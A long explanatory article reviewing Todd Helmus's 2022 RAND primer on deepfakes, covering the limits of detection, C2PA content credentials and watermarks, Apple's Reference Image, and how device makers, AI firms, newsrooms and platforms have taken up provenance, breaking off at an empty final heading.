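# Todd Helmus's case for content provenance and authentication standards against synthetic media

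## What did Helmus argue, and why did he doubt detection?

Todd C. Helmus, a behavioral scientist at RAND, an American policy research organization, studies disinformation and propaganda. His earlier work includes an experiment that tested Russian propaganda and ways to counter it. *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) is a short primer for policymakers on AI-made fakes, the harm they might do and the possible responses. Helmus recommended wider use of provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and was pessimistic about software that tries to spot fakes.

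Synthetic media is images, video, audio or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not, though Helmus uses the word more loosely to include headshots of people who do not exist. Detection means judging from a file's content whether it is synthetic. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, often invisibly, that software can later read. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. It does not require a deepfake. Helmus gives the example of Donald Trump, who as president began calling the Access Hollywood tape "fake" before deepfakes were much of a concern.

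### The 2022 primer

Helmus based the primer on a review of published work and on conversations with 12 disinformation experts. He took a fairly measured view of the threat. Commentators had expected a deepfake to disrupt the 2020 US election, but none did. The best-known deepfakes of the time, a series of TikTok videos of a fake Tom Cruise, took two months of model training, two graphics processors costing more than $5,000 each, frame-by-frame checking and a skilled impersonator. He also cited an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger in which deepfakes were no better than text headlines or audio at persuading people of invented scandals.

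Helmus expected the practical obstacles to making deepfakes to disappear, until anyone could make a realistic one with a phone app. Those obstacles have mostly disappeared. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, asked popular AI tools for false election images, video and audio. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool produced convincing fakes.

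The primer covers five responses: detection, provenance, regulation, open-source and journalistic tools such as reverse image search, and media literacy. Helmus's five recommendations differ slightly from that list. He begins with wargames, deterrence and intelligence on what foreign adversaries are planning, then moves to detection, media literacy, better tools for journalists and, last, wider adoption of provenance. He does not rank the methods or say that their order reflects priority.

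Helmus discusses provenance briefly and makes a modest claim for it. He writes that the technology is "not a panacea for deepfakes," but that it gives viewers of a photograph, video or recording a way to gain confidence that nobody has synthetically altered it, and gives reputable news organizations a way to build public trust in what they publish. Both benefits concern genuine material, such as a real picture that a photographer can back up with the right camera software. A missing record proves little either way, since an honest photographer may have left the feature off.

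### An arms race that favors the forger

Helmus acknowledged that detection had improved a good deal, but he argued that deepfakes had improved too, in an arms race "decidedly in favor of those creating the deepfake content."

Helmus doubted detection partly because of how the deepfakes of that period worked. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a generator that makes images from random noise with a discriminator that judges whether an image is authentic or came from the generator. The two train against each other until the discriminator classifies the generator's images as authentic. A deepfake detector is in effect another discriminator, so a forger who obtains one can train a generator against it. Helmus cites a warning from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, that adversaries will quickly use public detectors to build fakes that those detectors miss.

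Forgers sometimes do not need the software to evade detection, because a description of the cue is enough. In 2018 Li, Chang and Lyu showed that people in deepfake videos did not blink at the rate real people do. Helmus reports that deepfake makers corrected the blinking within weeks. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have also largely disappeared as giveaways.

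Timing helps the forger as well. Developers train detectors on known fakes, and Helmus borrows from the analyst Tim Hwang the idea that an adversary could build a custom generator and hold it back until, say, the week before an election. The detectors would then face an unfamiliar kind of fake just when a mistake cost most. (Hwang also thought that investigators would probably catch a major operation in the end. Helmus agreed, but expected that protection to weaken as deepfakes became cheap.)

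### The mathematical limit

Helmus's more serious objection is that detection may reach a hard limit, whereas detectors could in principle regain the lead in an arms race. He quotes his RAND colleague Christian Johnson on a "fundamental mathematical limit" to any detector's ability to tell real images from synthetic ones, and also cites a paper by Agarwal and Varshney. Helmus takes this to mean that as GANs produce higher-resolution images, even good detectors will be unable to tell real from fake.

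The general idea fits in one formula. Take a collection of files, half real and half fake. Any detector, however sophisticated, amounts to a rule for which files to flag. Its accuracy is half the share of fakes it flags plus half the share of real files it passes. Rearranged, that is ½(1 + share of fakes flagged − share of real files flagged). Statisticians call the largest value this difference can reach, over every possible rule, the total variation distance between the real files and the fake ones. So:

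best accuracy = ½(1 + total variation distance)

The distance ranges from 0, when the two kinds of file follow identical statistics and no detector can beat a coin toss, to 1, when they never overlap and a perfect detector exists. A distance of 0.2 allows at most 60% accuracy, and more computing power or training data can't raise that limit. A forger who reduces the distance lowers the limit for every detector, including future ones.

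In *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, which Helmus cites, Agarwal and Varshney (2019) treat an image as n pixels and ask how often the best statistical test would mistake a GAN's output for a real picture, or the reverse. They define OPT as the smallest distance from real images that the GAN's design allows. If distance is measured by total variation, the probability of error is at most (1 − OPT²)^(n/2). The formula does not show how far real generators have narrowed the distance, and on this point the paper's view is less pessimistic than his.

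That is an upper bound on the detector's error, so it guarantees the detector some accuracy but doesn't guarantee that a forger can evade it. The guarantee weakens as OPT shrinks, which is how the paper supports Helmus. But the bound falls exponentially as the number of pixels grows. For an image of a million pixels, an OPT of 0.01 puts the error far below one in a trillion. An OPT of 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.61, which is worse than guessing and so guarantees nothing. Flaws too small to matter in one pixel add up over a million, so a generator has to be extraordinarily good to make the guarantee useless.

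Higher resolution therefore helps the detector, if everything else stays the same. Agarwal and Varshney themselves conclude that if people demanded very high resolution before trusting an image, only an extremely accurate GAN could escape detection. Helmus may have used "resolution" loosely to mean realism, in which case his point still holds. The numbers above are also too generous, because the proof assumes that pixels are independent of each other, and in real photographs neighboring pixels are not. A limit seems to exist, and better generators seem to move toward it, but how close they have come is an empirical question.

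### What accuracy figures can and cannot show

Helmus drew his empirical evidence from Facebook's deepfake detection challenge, in which more than 2,000 entrants built and tested models. By his account, detectors reached 82% accuracy on a public set of deepfakes but only 65% on a "black box" set of real-world examples that the organizers had not shared. He calls the drop unsurprising given the mathematical limit.

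The detectors may have learned quirks of the public set that didn't help them with unfamiliar material. That would explain the Facebook result at least as well as a hard limit on detection. Either a limit or a shortage of relevant training examples would produce low scores, but retraining could fix only the shortage. The result is therefore decent evidence for the arms race but weak evidence that detection has a hard limit.

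An accurate detector can also be wrong about most of the videos it flags when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, and that a detector is right 90% of the time on real and fake videos alike. It catches 90 of the 100 fakes, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 real videos, so eleven of every twelve flagged videos are real. A platform that showed these flags to the public would add to the liar's dividend, because anyone embarrassed by a real recording could cite its flag as evidence that it was fake.

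The same detector's flags are correct much more often in a newsroom that checks only suspicious clips. If half of those clips are fake, nine in ten flags are correct. Much of the disagreement over whether detection "works" arises because people are thinking of different uses.

### Detectors since 2022

The most useful later test is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Users tended to submit what they could not judge for themselves, so the set is probably harder to classify than typical online media.

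Chandra and colleagues first tested open-source detectors as released, then retrained them on 60% of the new material and tested them on the other 40%. For each medium, the table shows the open-source detector that did best after retraining. Scores are AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the accuracy, not the AUC, of the best commercial product.

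| Medium | Open-source detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on the 2024 material | AUC after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 89% |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 82% |

Scores fall from the first column to the second, as they did in the Facebook result, but more steeply. Across all the detectors in the study, AUC dropped by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The details illustrate the arms race Helmus described. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator than the GANs he discussed. Even after retraining, audio detectors were 17.94% less accurate on clips with background music, which deepfake makers often add.

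The recovery after retraining matters just as much, because it suggests that detectors in 2024, though behind the forgers, had not reached their limit. The diffusion gap shrank from 21.3% to 5.4% once the detectors had seen examples. Image detectors improved least, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the small number of training images.

The commercial detectors did better than Helmus's account would suggest. The best image product had a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of the images it flagged were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Its precision also depends on how common fakes are. About 63% of the benchmark's images seem to have been fake, because a model that flagged nearly everything was right 63% of the time. The product must therefore have wrongly flagged about one real image in a hundred. Among 10,000 images with 100 fakes, it would catch 71 and raise roughly a hundred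 false alarms. That is far fewer than 990, and accurate enough to help a human reviewer but not to label posts automatically.

The audio figure may be unreliable. When sources could not settle whether a clip was fake, the labelers marked it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which inflates those detectors' scores. All the products date from December 2024, so these scores don't describe the detectors or the fakes of late 2026.

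No commercial product reached 90%, the level that Chandra and colleagues set as a floor for trained human analysts. Besides examining the file itself, the analysts ran reverse image searches, found the original footage and checked whether the source was trustworthy. Some of their lead over software came from working out where a file had come from, which is the kind of information that provenance is meant to supply in advance.

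### People and chatbots

Ordinary viewers are in a worse position than the analysts. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults correctly identify images from early versions of the Midjourney generator about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

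Many people now ask chatbots whether content is authentic. To test the chatbots' answers, Brennan Center researchers fed their own fake election material back to them and asked whether it was real. Most chatbots got it wrong, Ahmed writes, even on images they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, a coauthor of the study, called them "uniformly bad" at the task in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Some chatbots credited AI images to real photographers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, also got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake content circulating online.

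General-purpose chatbots are not built for detection, so their failures are weak evidence about the best software, but they do indicate what help most people can get. In August 2026 a California law began to require AI companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate. Most chatbots do not look for this data, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*. Norden told Hendrix that Google's Gemini was the only chatbot his team had found reading the metadata after the law took effect, and that its performance improved. Gemini improved because it read a record attached to the file, not because it got better at detection.

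### Why he still wanted more detection

Despite these doubts, Helmus's second recommendation is that the government, researchers and platforms keep investing in detection, and the measures he proposes address the weaknesses he had described. A "deepfake zoo," a shared collection of known deepfakes, would give developers current examples to train on. The retraining results suggest that this would help, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that commercial detectors may be ahead mainly because their training data is better chosen.

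He also wanted the government and industry to spread "radioactive" training data, meaning images or videos with imperceptible changes that leave an identifiable mark on any model trained on them. Helmus cites experiments in which Sablayrolles and colleagues detected with high confidence that a model had been trained on such data, even when it made up only 1% of the training set. He also cites Yu and colleagues, who found that similar marks carry over into a generator's output. In terms of the formula, the marking deliberately keeps real and fake files apart, so the distance between them cannot shrink to zero. The method works only against forgers who use the marked data. Hwang, from whom Helmus takes the proposal, accepted that sophisticated groups would collect their own data, but thought the extra burden on them worthwhile.

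The third measure is to restrict access to the best detectors, perhaps by holding government-funded ones in a strategic reserve, so that forgers cannot train against them. This is hard to reconcile with his fourth recommendation, where he lists high-quality detectors first among the needs of journalists and civil society groups. Giving access only to vetted newsrooms might satisfy both aims. Helmus suggests that government and industry could discuss access, but concedes that coordinating the two would be difficult.

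Helmus treats detection and provenance as complements. Detection is meant for checking suspicious files with no history, while provenance helps honest sources get people to believe genuine ones.

Two years later, Helmus returned to the subject with Bilva Chandra (not Nuria Chandra, the lead author of the Deepfake-Eval study). *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses* (Helmus and Chandra, 2024) reviews published work on the threats from generative AI and summarizes the strengths and limitations of the major policy proposals. RAND's abstract describes "tangible and detailed" solutions, but Helmus and Chandra write in their introduction that they avoid specific recommendations. Helmus's own recommendation to expand provenance dates from 2022.

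## How do signed credentials and watermarks work, and what can they prove?

The provenance system that Helmus describes came from the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), an Adobe-led group that promotes provenance and builds tools for it. When a photographer turns on a secure mode on a smartphone, the phone records details of the shot in the image's metadata, then protects the picture and metadata with a hash and a digital signature. When the photo appears on a news site or social network, it carries an encircled "i" icon. Clicking the icon shows the original picture, any edits, and when, where and with what device the photographer took it.

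A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. It shows who signed a file and whether the file has changed since. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

Helmus's description is still broadly accurate. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now sets the details. It brought together the CAI and a similar effort, Project Origin, and issued its technical standard in January 2022. C2PA calls the signed records that follow this standard Content Credentials.

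### One news photo, step by step

According to C2PA (2025), each signed record, or manifest, has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as how someone made or edited it. A claim ties the assertions together, and a signature seals the claim.

1. The camera writes its assertions. The standard requires a list of actions, here just "created", and the camera may add its model and the time.
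2. The camera hashes the image and stores the hash as another required assertion, which binds the manifest to that exact image.
3. The camera signs the claim with its secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key. The manifest travels inside the image file.
4. An editor at the newspaper crops the picture. The editing software checks the camera's manifest, then adds a new one that lists the crop, points to the old manifest, records the result of the check and holds a hash of the cropped image. The software signs this manifest with its own key.
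5. On publication, the newspaper can add a manifest signed in its own name.

A reader's software hashes the published image and compares the result with the hash in the newest manifest. It also verifies the signatures and looks for the signers' certificate authorities on C2PA's trust list. If all the checks pass, the reader sees that the picture came from a camera, that someone cropped it, and that the newspaper published it.

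If someone changes one pixel and saves the file without signing it, the hashes no longer match and the software reports the credential as invalid. That result doesn't show whether a forger altered the image or a messaging app compressed it. If someone removes the metadata instead, for example by taking a screenshot, the software finds no credential, as with most genuine photos.

Even a successful check depends on the editing software having checked the original and recorded the crop accurately. The reader's software can verify the camera's signature on the first manifest, but it can't recompute the camera's hash because the crop removed some of the pixels.

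A successful check also doesn't show that the picture depicts what its publisher says it does. C2PA states that credentials show whether a record is intact and who signed it, not whether its contents are true. A genuine photo of last year's flood can appear above a caption naming the wrong city. A trusted timestamp helps only a little, since it proves that the file existed by a certain time, not that the photographer took the picture that day.

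### Watermarks

Helmus mentions watermarks only as a visible label that a platform might place over a deepfake it has already detected. The marked training data he recommends is closer to an invisible watermark, but he does not call it one. Most watermarks that AI companies now put in their output are invisible. An encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a matching decoder reads them back as a string of bits. The signal is in the picture itself, so it survives when the metadata is lost.

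In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues embedded a 256-bit code in 500 AI-generated images with Pixel Seal, a watermarking tool from Meta. The decoder recovered 99.9% of the bits on average. It matched 50.2% on the same images without a watermark, no better than guessing. The researchers counted a watermark as present if more than 75% of the bits matched.

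The threshold determines how often a detector wrongly flags an unmarked image. If each bit of an unmarked image has an even chance of matching, the number of matches averages 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The 75% threshold is 192 matches, eight standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one in 100 trillion unmarked images would reach it by chance. A threshold of 60% would catch more of the damaged watermarks, but it would also flag about one unmarked image in 1,400.

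Real detectors still make mistakes. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. If the tool's threshold is about as strict as 75%, chance matches are unlikely to explain these results.

Ordinary editing does limited damage to a good watermark. Nemecek and colleagues compressed their images, cropped them by 10%, and simulated a screenshot passing through social media. In the worst case, the decoder still recovered 90% of the bits. But in a Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Attackers who work out the algorithm can also add a watermark to an image that should not have one. A public decoder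 makes both attacks easier because attackers can keep testing their work against it. Helmus saw the same dilemma with public deepfake detectors.

### Recovering a lost record

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's content and used to find matching copies in a database. Unlike an ordinary hash, it is designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the file. One way to make a fingerprint is to reduce a copy of a picture to a very low resolution and compute the code from that copy. Fingerprinting doesn't alter the original picture, so there is no watermark to remove, but two different pictures can occasionally produce the same fingerprint.

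"Durable" Content Credentials use watermarks and fingerprints as backups, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies describe as two additional layers of preservation. In the flood example, the newspaper would store a copy of its manifest in an online repository and embed a watermark containing an ID number. If a social network strips the metadata, a checker can read the ID and retrieve the manifest. If the watermark is gone too, the checker can search by fingerprint. C2PA recommends that a person review any matches from that search.

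If a social network compresses or resizes the picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the recovered manifest, which is a hash of the newspaper's file. The checker then has good reason to think that the picture derives from the newspaper's, but can't rule out that someone altered it along the way.

Young and colleagues treat this difference as decisive. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one signed, and all 20 came down to two routes. Either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint match alone was never enough. (The 20 in 60 is a count of cases, not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable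 record until C2PA is more common.)

Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, suggests that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. If checkers followed that advice, durable credentials would help ordinary social media users less than the name implies. An investigator could trace a compressed copy of the flood photo back to the newspaper, but the public tool would show nothing unless the social network had kept the original record and signed its own changes.

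### What each mark is evidence of

A camera's signature is evidence that a file came from a camera, and an AI generator's watermark is evidence that AI made or altered it. Neither shows whether the caption is true. A missing credential does not show that a file is fake, nor does a missing watermark show that it is authentic, since many generators add no watermark and attackers can remove one.

Helmus has since co-written *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a 2025 RAND commentary, with Alicia Revitsky Locker and Chad Heitzenrater. Nemecek and colleagues cite it for the argument that C2PA is not enough on its own to counter misinformation because it depends on voluntary adoption.

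An image's signed credential and its watermark can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues call this the Integrity Clash. They signed each of their 500 watermarked AI images with a manifest that listed an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin, as the standard allows. Every manifest passed the cryptographic check, while the watermark still identified every image as AI-made. The CAI's public checking site showed one of the images as edited by a person and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognize the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. They argue that a certificate from a trusted issuer would remove the warning, though they didn't test one.

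The manifests in the experiment left the images' origin blank and contained no claim that a person had made them. The site did nothing to draw attention to the gap. A clearer display would solve part of the problem. Nemecek and colleagues propose checking the manifest and the watermark together and flagging conflicts. Their method sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, but they had embedded the watermarks themselves and knew which code to look for. A public checker would need access to many companies' decoders, which some companies may prefer to keep private.

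An attacker can also make a real photo look fake. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photo. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture, and a crude checker then labels the whole photo AI-generated. This would help anyone hoping to benefit from the liar's dividend. Showing viewers which part of the picture changed, next to a thumbnail of the original, would defeat the trick in most cases.

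### Weaknesses in cameras and checking software

The Microsoft results depend on a company generating and signing the file on its own secure servers. Cameras are harder to protect because the person holding the camera may want to cheat. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results without secure hardware inside the device. This matters a good deal for Helmus's argument, which was mainly about photographers vouching for real pictures.

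*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that people can forge the camera credentials Android phones produce, although Young and colleagues thought phones were relatively tractable. The forgeable credentials include those from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently offers. By his account, Buchanan told the relevant parties at least 90 days before publishing, and Google appears to have removed the camera label from his demonstration video afterward.

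Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found faults in both the standard and the software that checks credentials. In one case, a user got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checker still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

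The researchers also replaced timestamps without any checker noticing, and changed the location recorded in a Pixel photo, because the standard lets a device leave parts of the file outside the hash. Age causes trouble too. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. (C2PA's answer to expiring certificates is to add a trusted timestamp before they run out.)

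Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, financial disclosures or journalism, which was one of the two uses Helmus had in mind. Most of these faults look fixable, though. C2PA could require revocation checks and tie timestamps to the signed data. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, although they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. These are engineering problems, unlike the mathematical limit that detection may face, but securing a device that an attacker holds is difficult.

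### Apple's alternative

In September 2026 Apple introduced its own solution, Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) objects that systems based on C2PA sign a picture only after software has processed it, so a compromised phone could alter it before signing. It adds that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits would be invisible to the viewer.

Apple's camera sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives it. The signed data forms a "digital negative", which nobody can view until software processes it. If the photographer chooses, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers, which check the signature, do the minimum processing needed to produce a picture, and sign the resulting reference image (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). The photographer can still edit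 the ordinary version of the photo. The newspaper could publish its crop of the flood picture and offer the uncropped reference image for comparison, so readers wouldn't have to trust the editing software.

Apple also provides better evidence of when a photo was taken. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and records the latest one in the negative as the earliest possible time of capture. It requests a second timestamp after the shot, which gives the latest possible time. A photographer out of signal for eight hours would get a window of at least eight hours, but that would still show that the photo wasn't taken during last year's flood.

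A signed photo can still be a photo of a screen. The sensor correctly signs the light that reaches it, with the current date, whether that light comes from a flood or from a screen showing a picture of one. Developers raised this objection soon after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple runs a private AI model that checks whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of its sensors, but a photographed screen might well pass, since the data would come from a real sensor. Gregory, who has worked on trusted cameras for the human rights group WITNESS, calls the design the most reliable yet seen for showing that a photo depicts reality. Apple briefed him before the launch, but he notes that its technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens.

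### Privacy

A record of who took a picture, where and with what device can endanger a photographer at a protest or in a war zone. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) examine C2PA metadata as a new source of data that others can store and use. They also examine how it connects to outside repositories, digital wallets and identity systems.

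C2PA has responded mainly by moving personal identity out of the core standard. A basic credential identifies the signing device, software or organization, and a person's name appears only if someone adds it separately. This removes the requirement to give a name, but an employer or a platform could still insist on one. A device's certificate might also let an observer link several pictures to one camera. Durable credentials also involve a repository that stores the manifests, and C2PA lets each repository set its own privacy policy. Some lookup services need only the watermark's ID number, while others receive the picture itself.

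Privacy also explains two of the security faults that Golaszewski and colleagues found. C2PA lets devices leave location data outside the hash so that a photographer can delete it later, but this also lets a forger replace it. Revocation checks are optional because the permitted method contacts the certificate authority online, which could reveal what someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA could have protected privacy without either weakness by using extra signatures for deletions and downloadable lists of revoked certificates.

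Apple puts the same signature on every reference image to avoid linking pictures to a particular phone, and says it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer. It also says its staff cannot see the negatives that its servers process. The developers quoted by InfoQ pointed out that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud working as described.

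## Have device makers, platforms and viewers taken up provenance?

According to Helmus, provenance works only if the photographer has it switched on when taking the picture, so he considered adoption critical. He called C2PA's January 2022 technical standard a "major step" toward adoption. The standard sets out how to write and read a provenance record, but companies don't have to use it.

Even a signed picture can lose its record before anyone sees it. The editing software has to preserve the record, the publisher has to keep it when posting the picture, the platform has to keep and display it, and the viewer has to look. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the device and each of these four later links work for 80% of files, independently of each other. Then:

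0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If each link works 80% of the time, only about 33% of files arrive with a readable record. Perfecting one link raises that share to only 41%. To raise it to 80%, every link would have to work about 96% of the time. If any link fails completely, no file arrives with a readable record.

### Cameras and phones

Google has come closest to meeting Helmus's condition, because owners of its Pixel 10 phone don't have to switch anything on. Every photo from the phone's own camera app carries Content Credentials, according to 9to5Google. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that Google is extending the feature to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

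Sony has worked with news organizations since 2023 but opened its provenance system to individuals only on December 2, 2026, according to Stout in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Photographers pay $24.99 a year for a license, which works on ten camera models. It covers only still images for individuals, while news organizations have been able to verify video since March 2026.

License holders can also use Camera Verify, which creates a web report on how a picture was taken and edited. The free plan allows one report a month, and $7.99 a month buys 30. The camera records depth information to show that it photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a screen, although the check can be inconclusive. Like any credential, a report can't verify a picture's caption, as Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) explains. Photographers can paste the report's link into a post, where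 it remains even if the platform deletes the picture's metadata.

Other camera makers are further behind. Stout reports that Leica builds signing into several cameras and that Canon launched a system for news organizations in May 2026. Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw and has not brought it back. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but have released nothing that uses it.

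Apple chose its own system, Reference Image, over C2PA, and photographers have to opt in. At launch it was unavailable in China, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could view reference images but not capture them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). Apple's decision puts provenance into a popular line of phones, but a platform that wants to show the origin of both iPhone and Pixel photos will have to support two systems.

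### AI generators

AI companies have mostly used provenance to mark their own products' output, rather than to authenticate genuine pictures as Helmus had in mind. Google says it has put its invisible SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*).

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. In May 2026, it announced three more steps in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*. It met C2PA's conformance requirements, which should help platforms read and preserve its records. It also added SynthID watermarks to its images and released a preview of a public tool for checking images. In July, it extended the watermark and the tool to audio.

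People do not yet have a single place to check for a watermark, even when companies share one. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) points out that Gemini recognized only content from Google's tools, so anyone checking a ChatGPT image had to use OpenAI's site. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal. The European Broadcasting Union's overview of these tools adds that OpenAI's checker could not check video and that Meta's missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, as Reuters found in July (EBU, 2026). A person with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several sites, and would learn little if all of them found nothing.

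Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large AI providers in August 2026, when laws requiring detection tools took effect. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one detector recognized every test image from its own company's generator.

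Records can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which right-clicking and saving a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, produced a copy without credentials. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026) notes that the makers of many image generators have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. Someone planning to deceive people can use one of those generators.

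### Newsrooms

News organizations handle several steps in the provenance chain themselves, so adoption should be easier for them. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union held a Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on October 13, 2026, which covered the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster, among other subjects. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), draws on the summit to assess what broadcasters can and can't yet do.

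Credentials are easier to adopt for still photos than for video. More of the photos reaching broadcasters now carry them, and Kodera writes that the system is starting to work for photos. Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support in 2025, and in a joint exhibit, Sony and Reuters showed live footage reaching editors almost in real time. Adobe's Premiere editing program supports the standard, but the specialized programs that many newsrooms use to edit news do not. A station's archives, video servers and encoders also need to support it.

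Kodera lists five tasks for broadcasters: sign footage at capture, use the organization's own identity, audit what the content management system keeps, require C2PA support from equipment suppliers, and measure how many credentials survive the workflow. The last task would replace an assumed 80% with a measured figure for part of the chain. Kodera also argues that C2PA's purpose has changed from exposing fakes to signing genuine material, which Helmus already emphasized in 2022.

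### Platforms

TikTok began reading Content Credentials in May 2024 to label AI images and videos made elsewhere, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024). Most big platforms have made similar promises, but independent tests have found that the platforms often don't keep them.

In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a Sora video, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. One clip isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but platforms process uploads automatically, so the test is decent evidence of how each treated such files at the time.

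Indicator ran a larger test that autumn, publishing 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with AI images, at 55%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, attributes many of the differences between platforms to the kinds of metadata each one reads.

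| Platform | AI posts labeled, March 2026 | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's tag, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's tags, but apparently not C2PA records |

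Meta marks pictures as AI-made with a line of ordinary metadata. Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a signed C2PA record, but they use different versions of the standard. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognized the output of two of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored about two-thirds. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. If all three had done so, LinkedIn and Pinterest would probably have labeled nearly everything without changing their software.

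Indicator found that every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share of AI content in March than in October, and TechSpot reports that Instagram plans to support C2PA. Helmus, however, was interested in whether a genuine photo reaches the viewer with its record intact. The Post's test comes closer to measuring that, and no platform passed it. Even if a press photographer in October 2025 had used a camera and software that supported content credentials, the credentials would probably have been lost on upload.

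### Why adoption is slow

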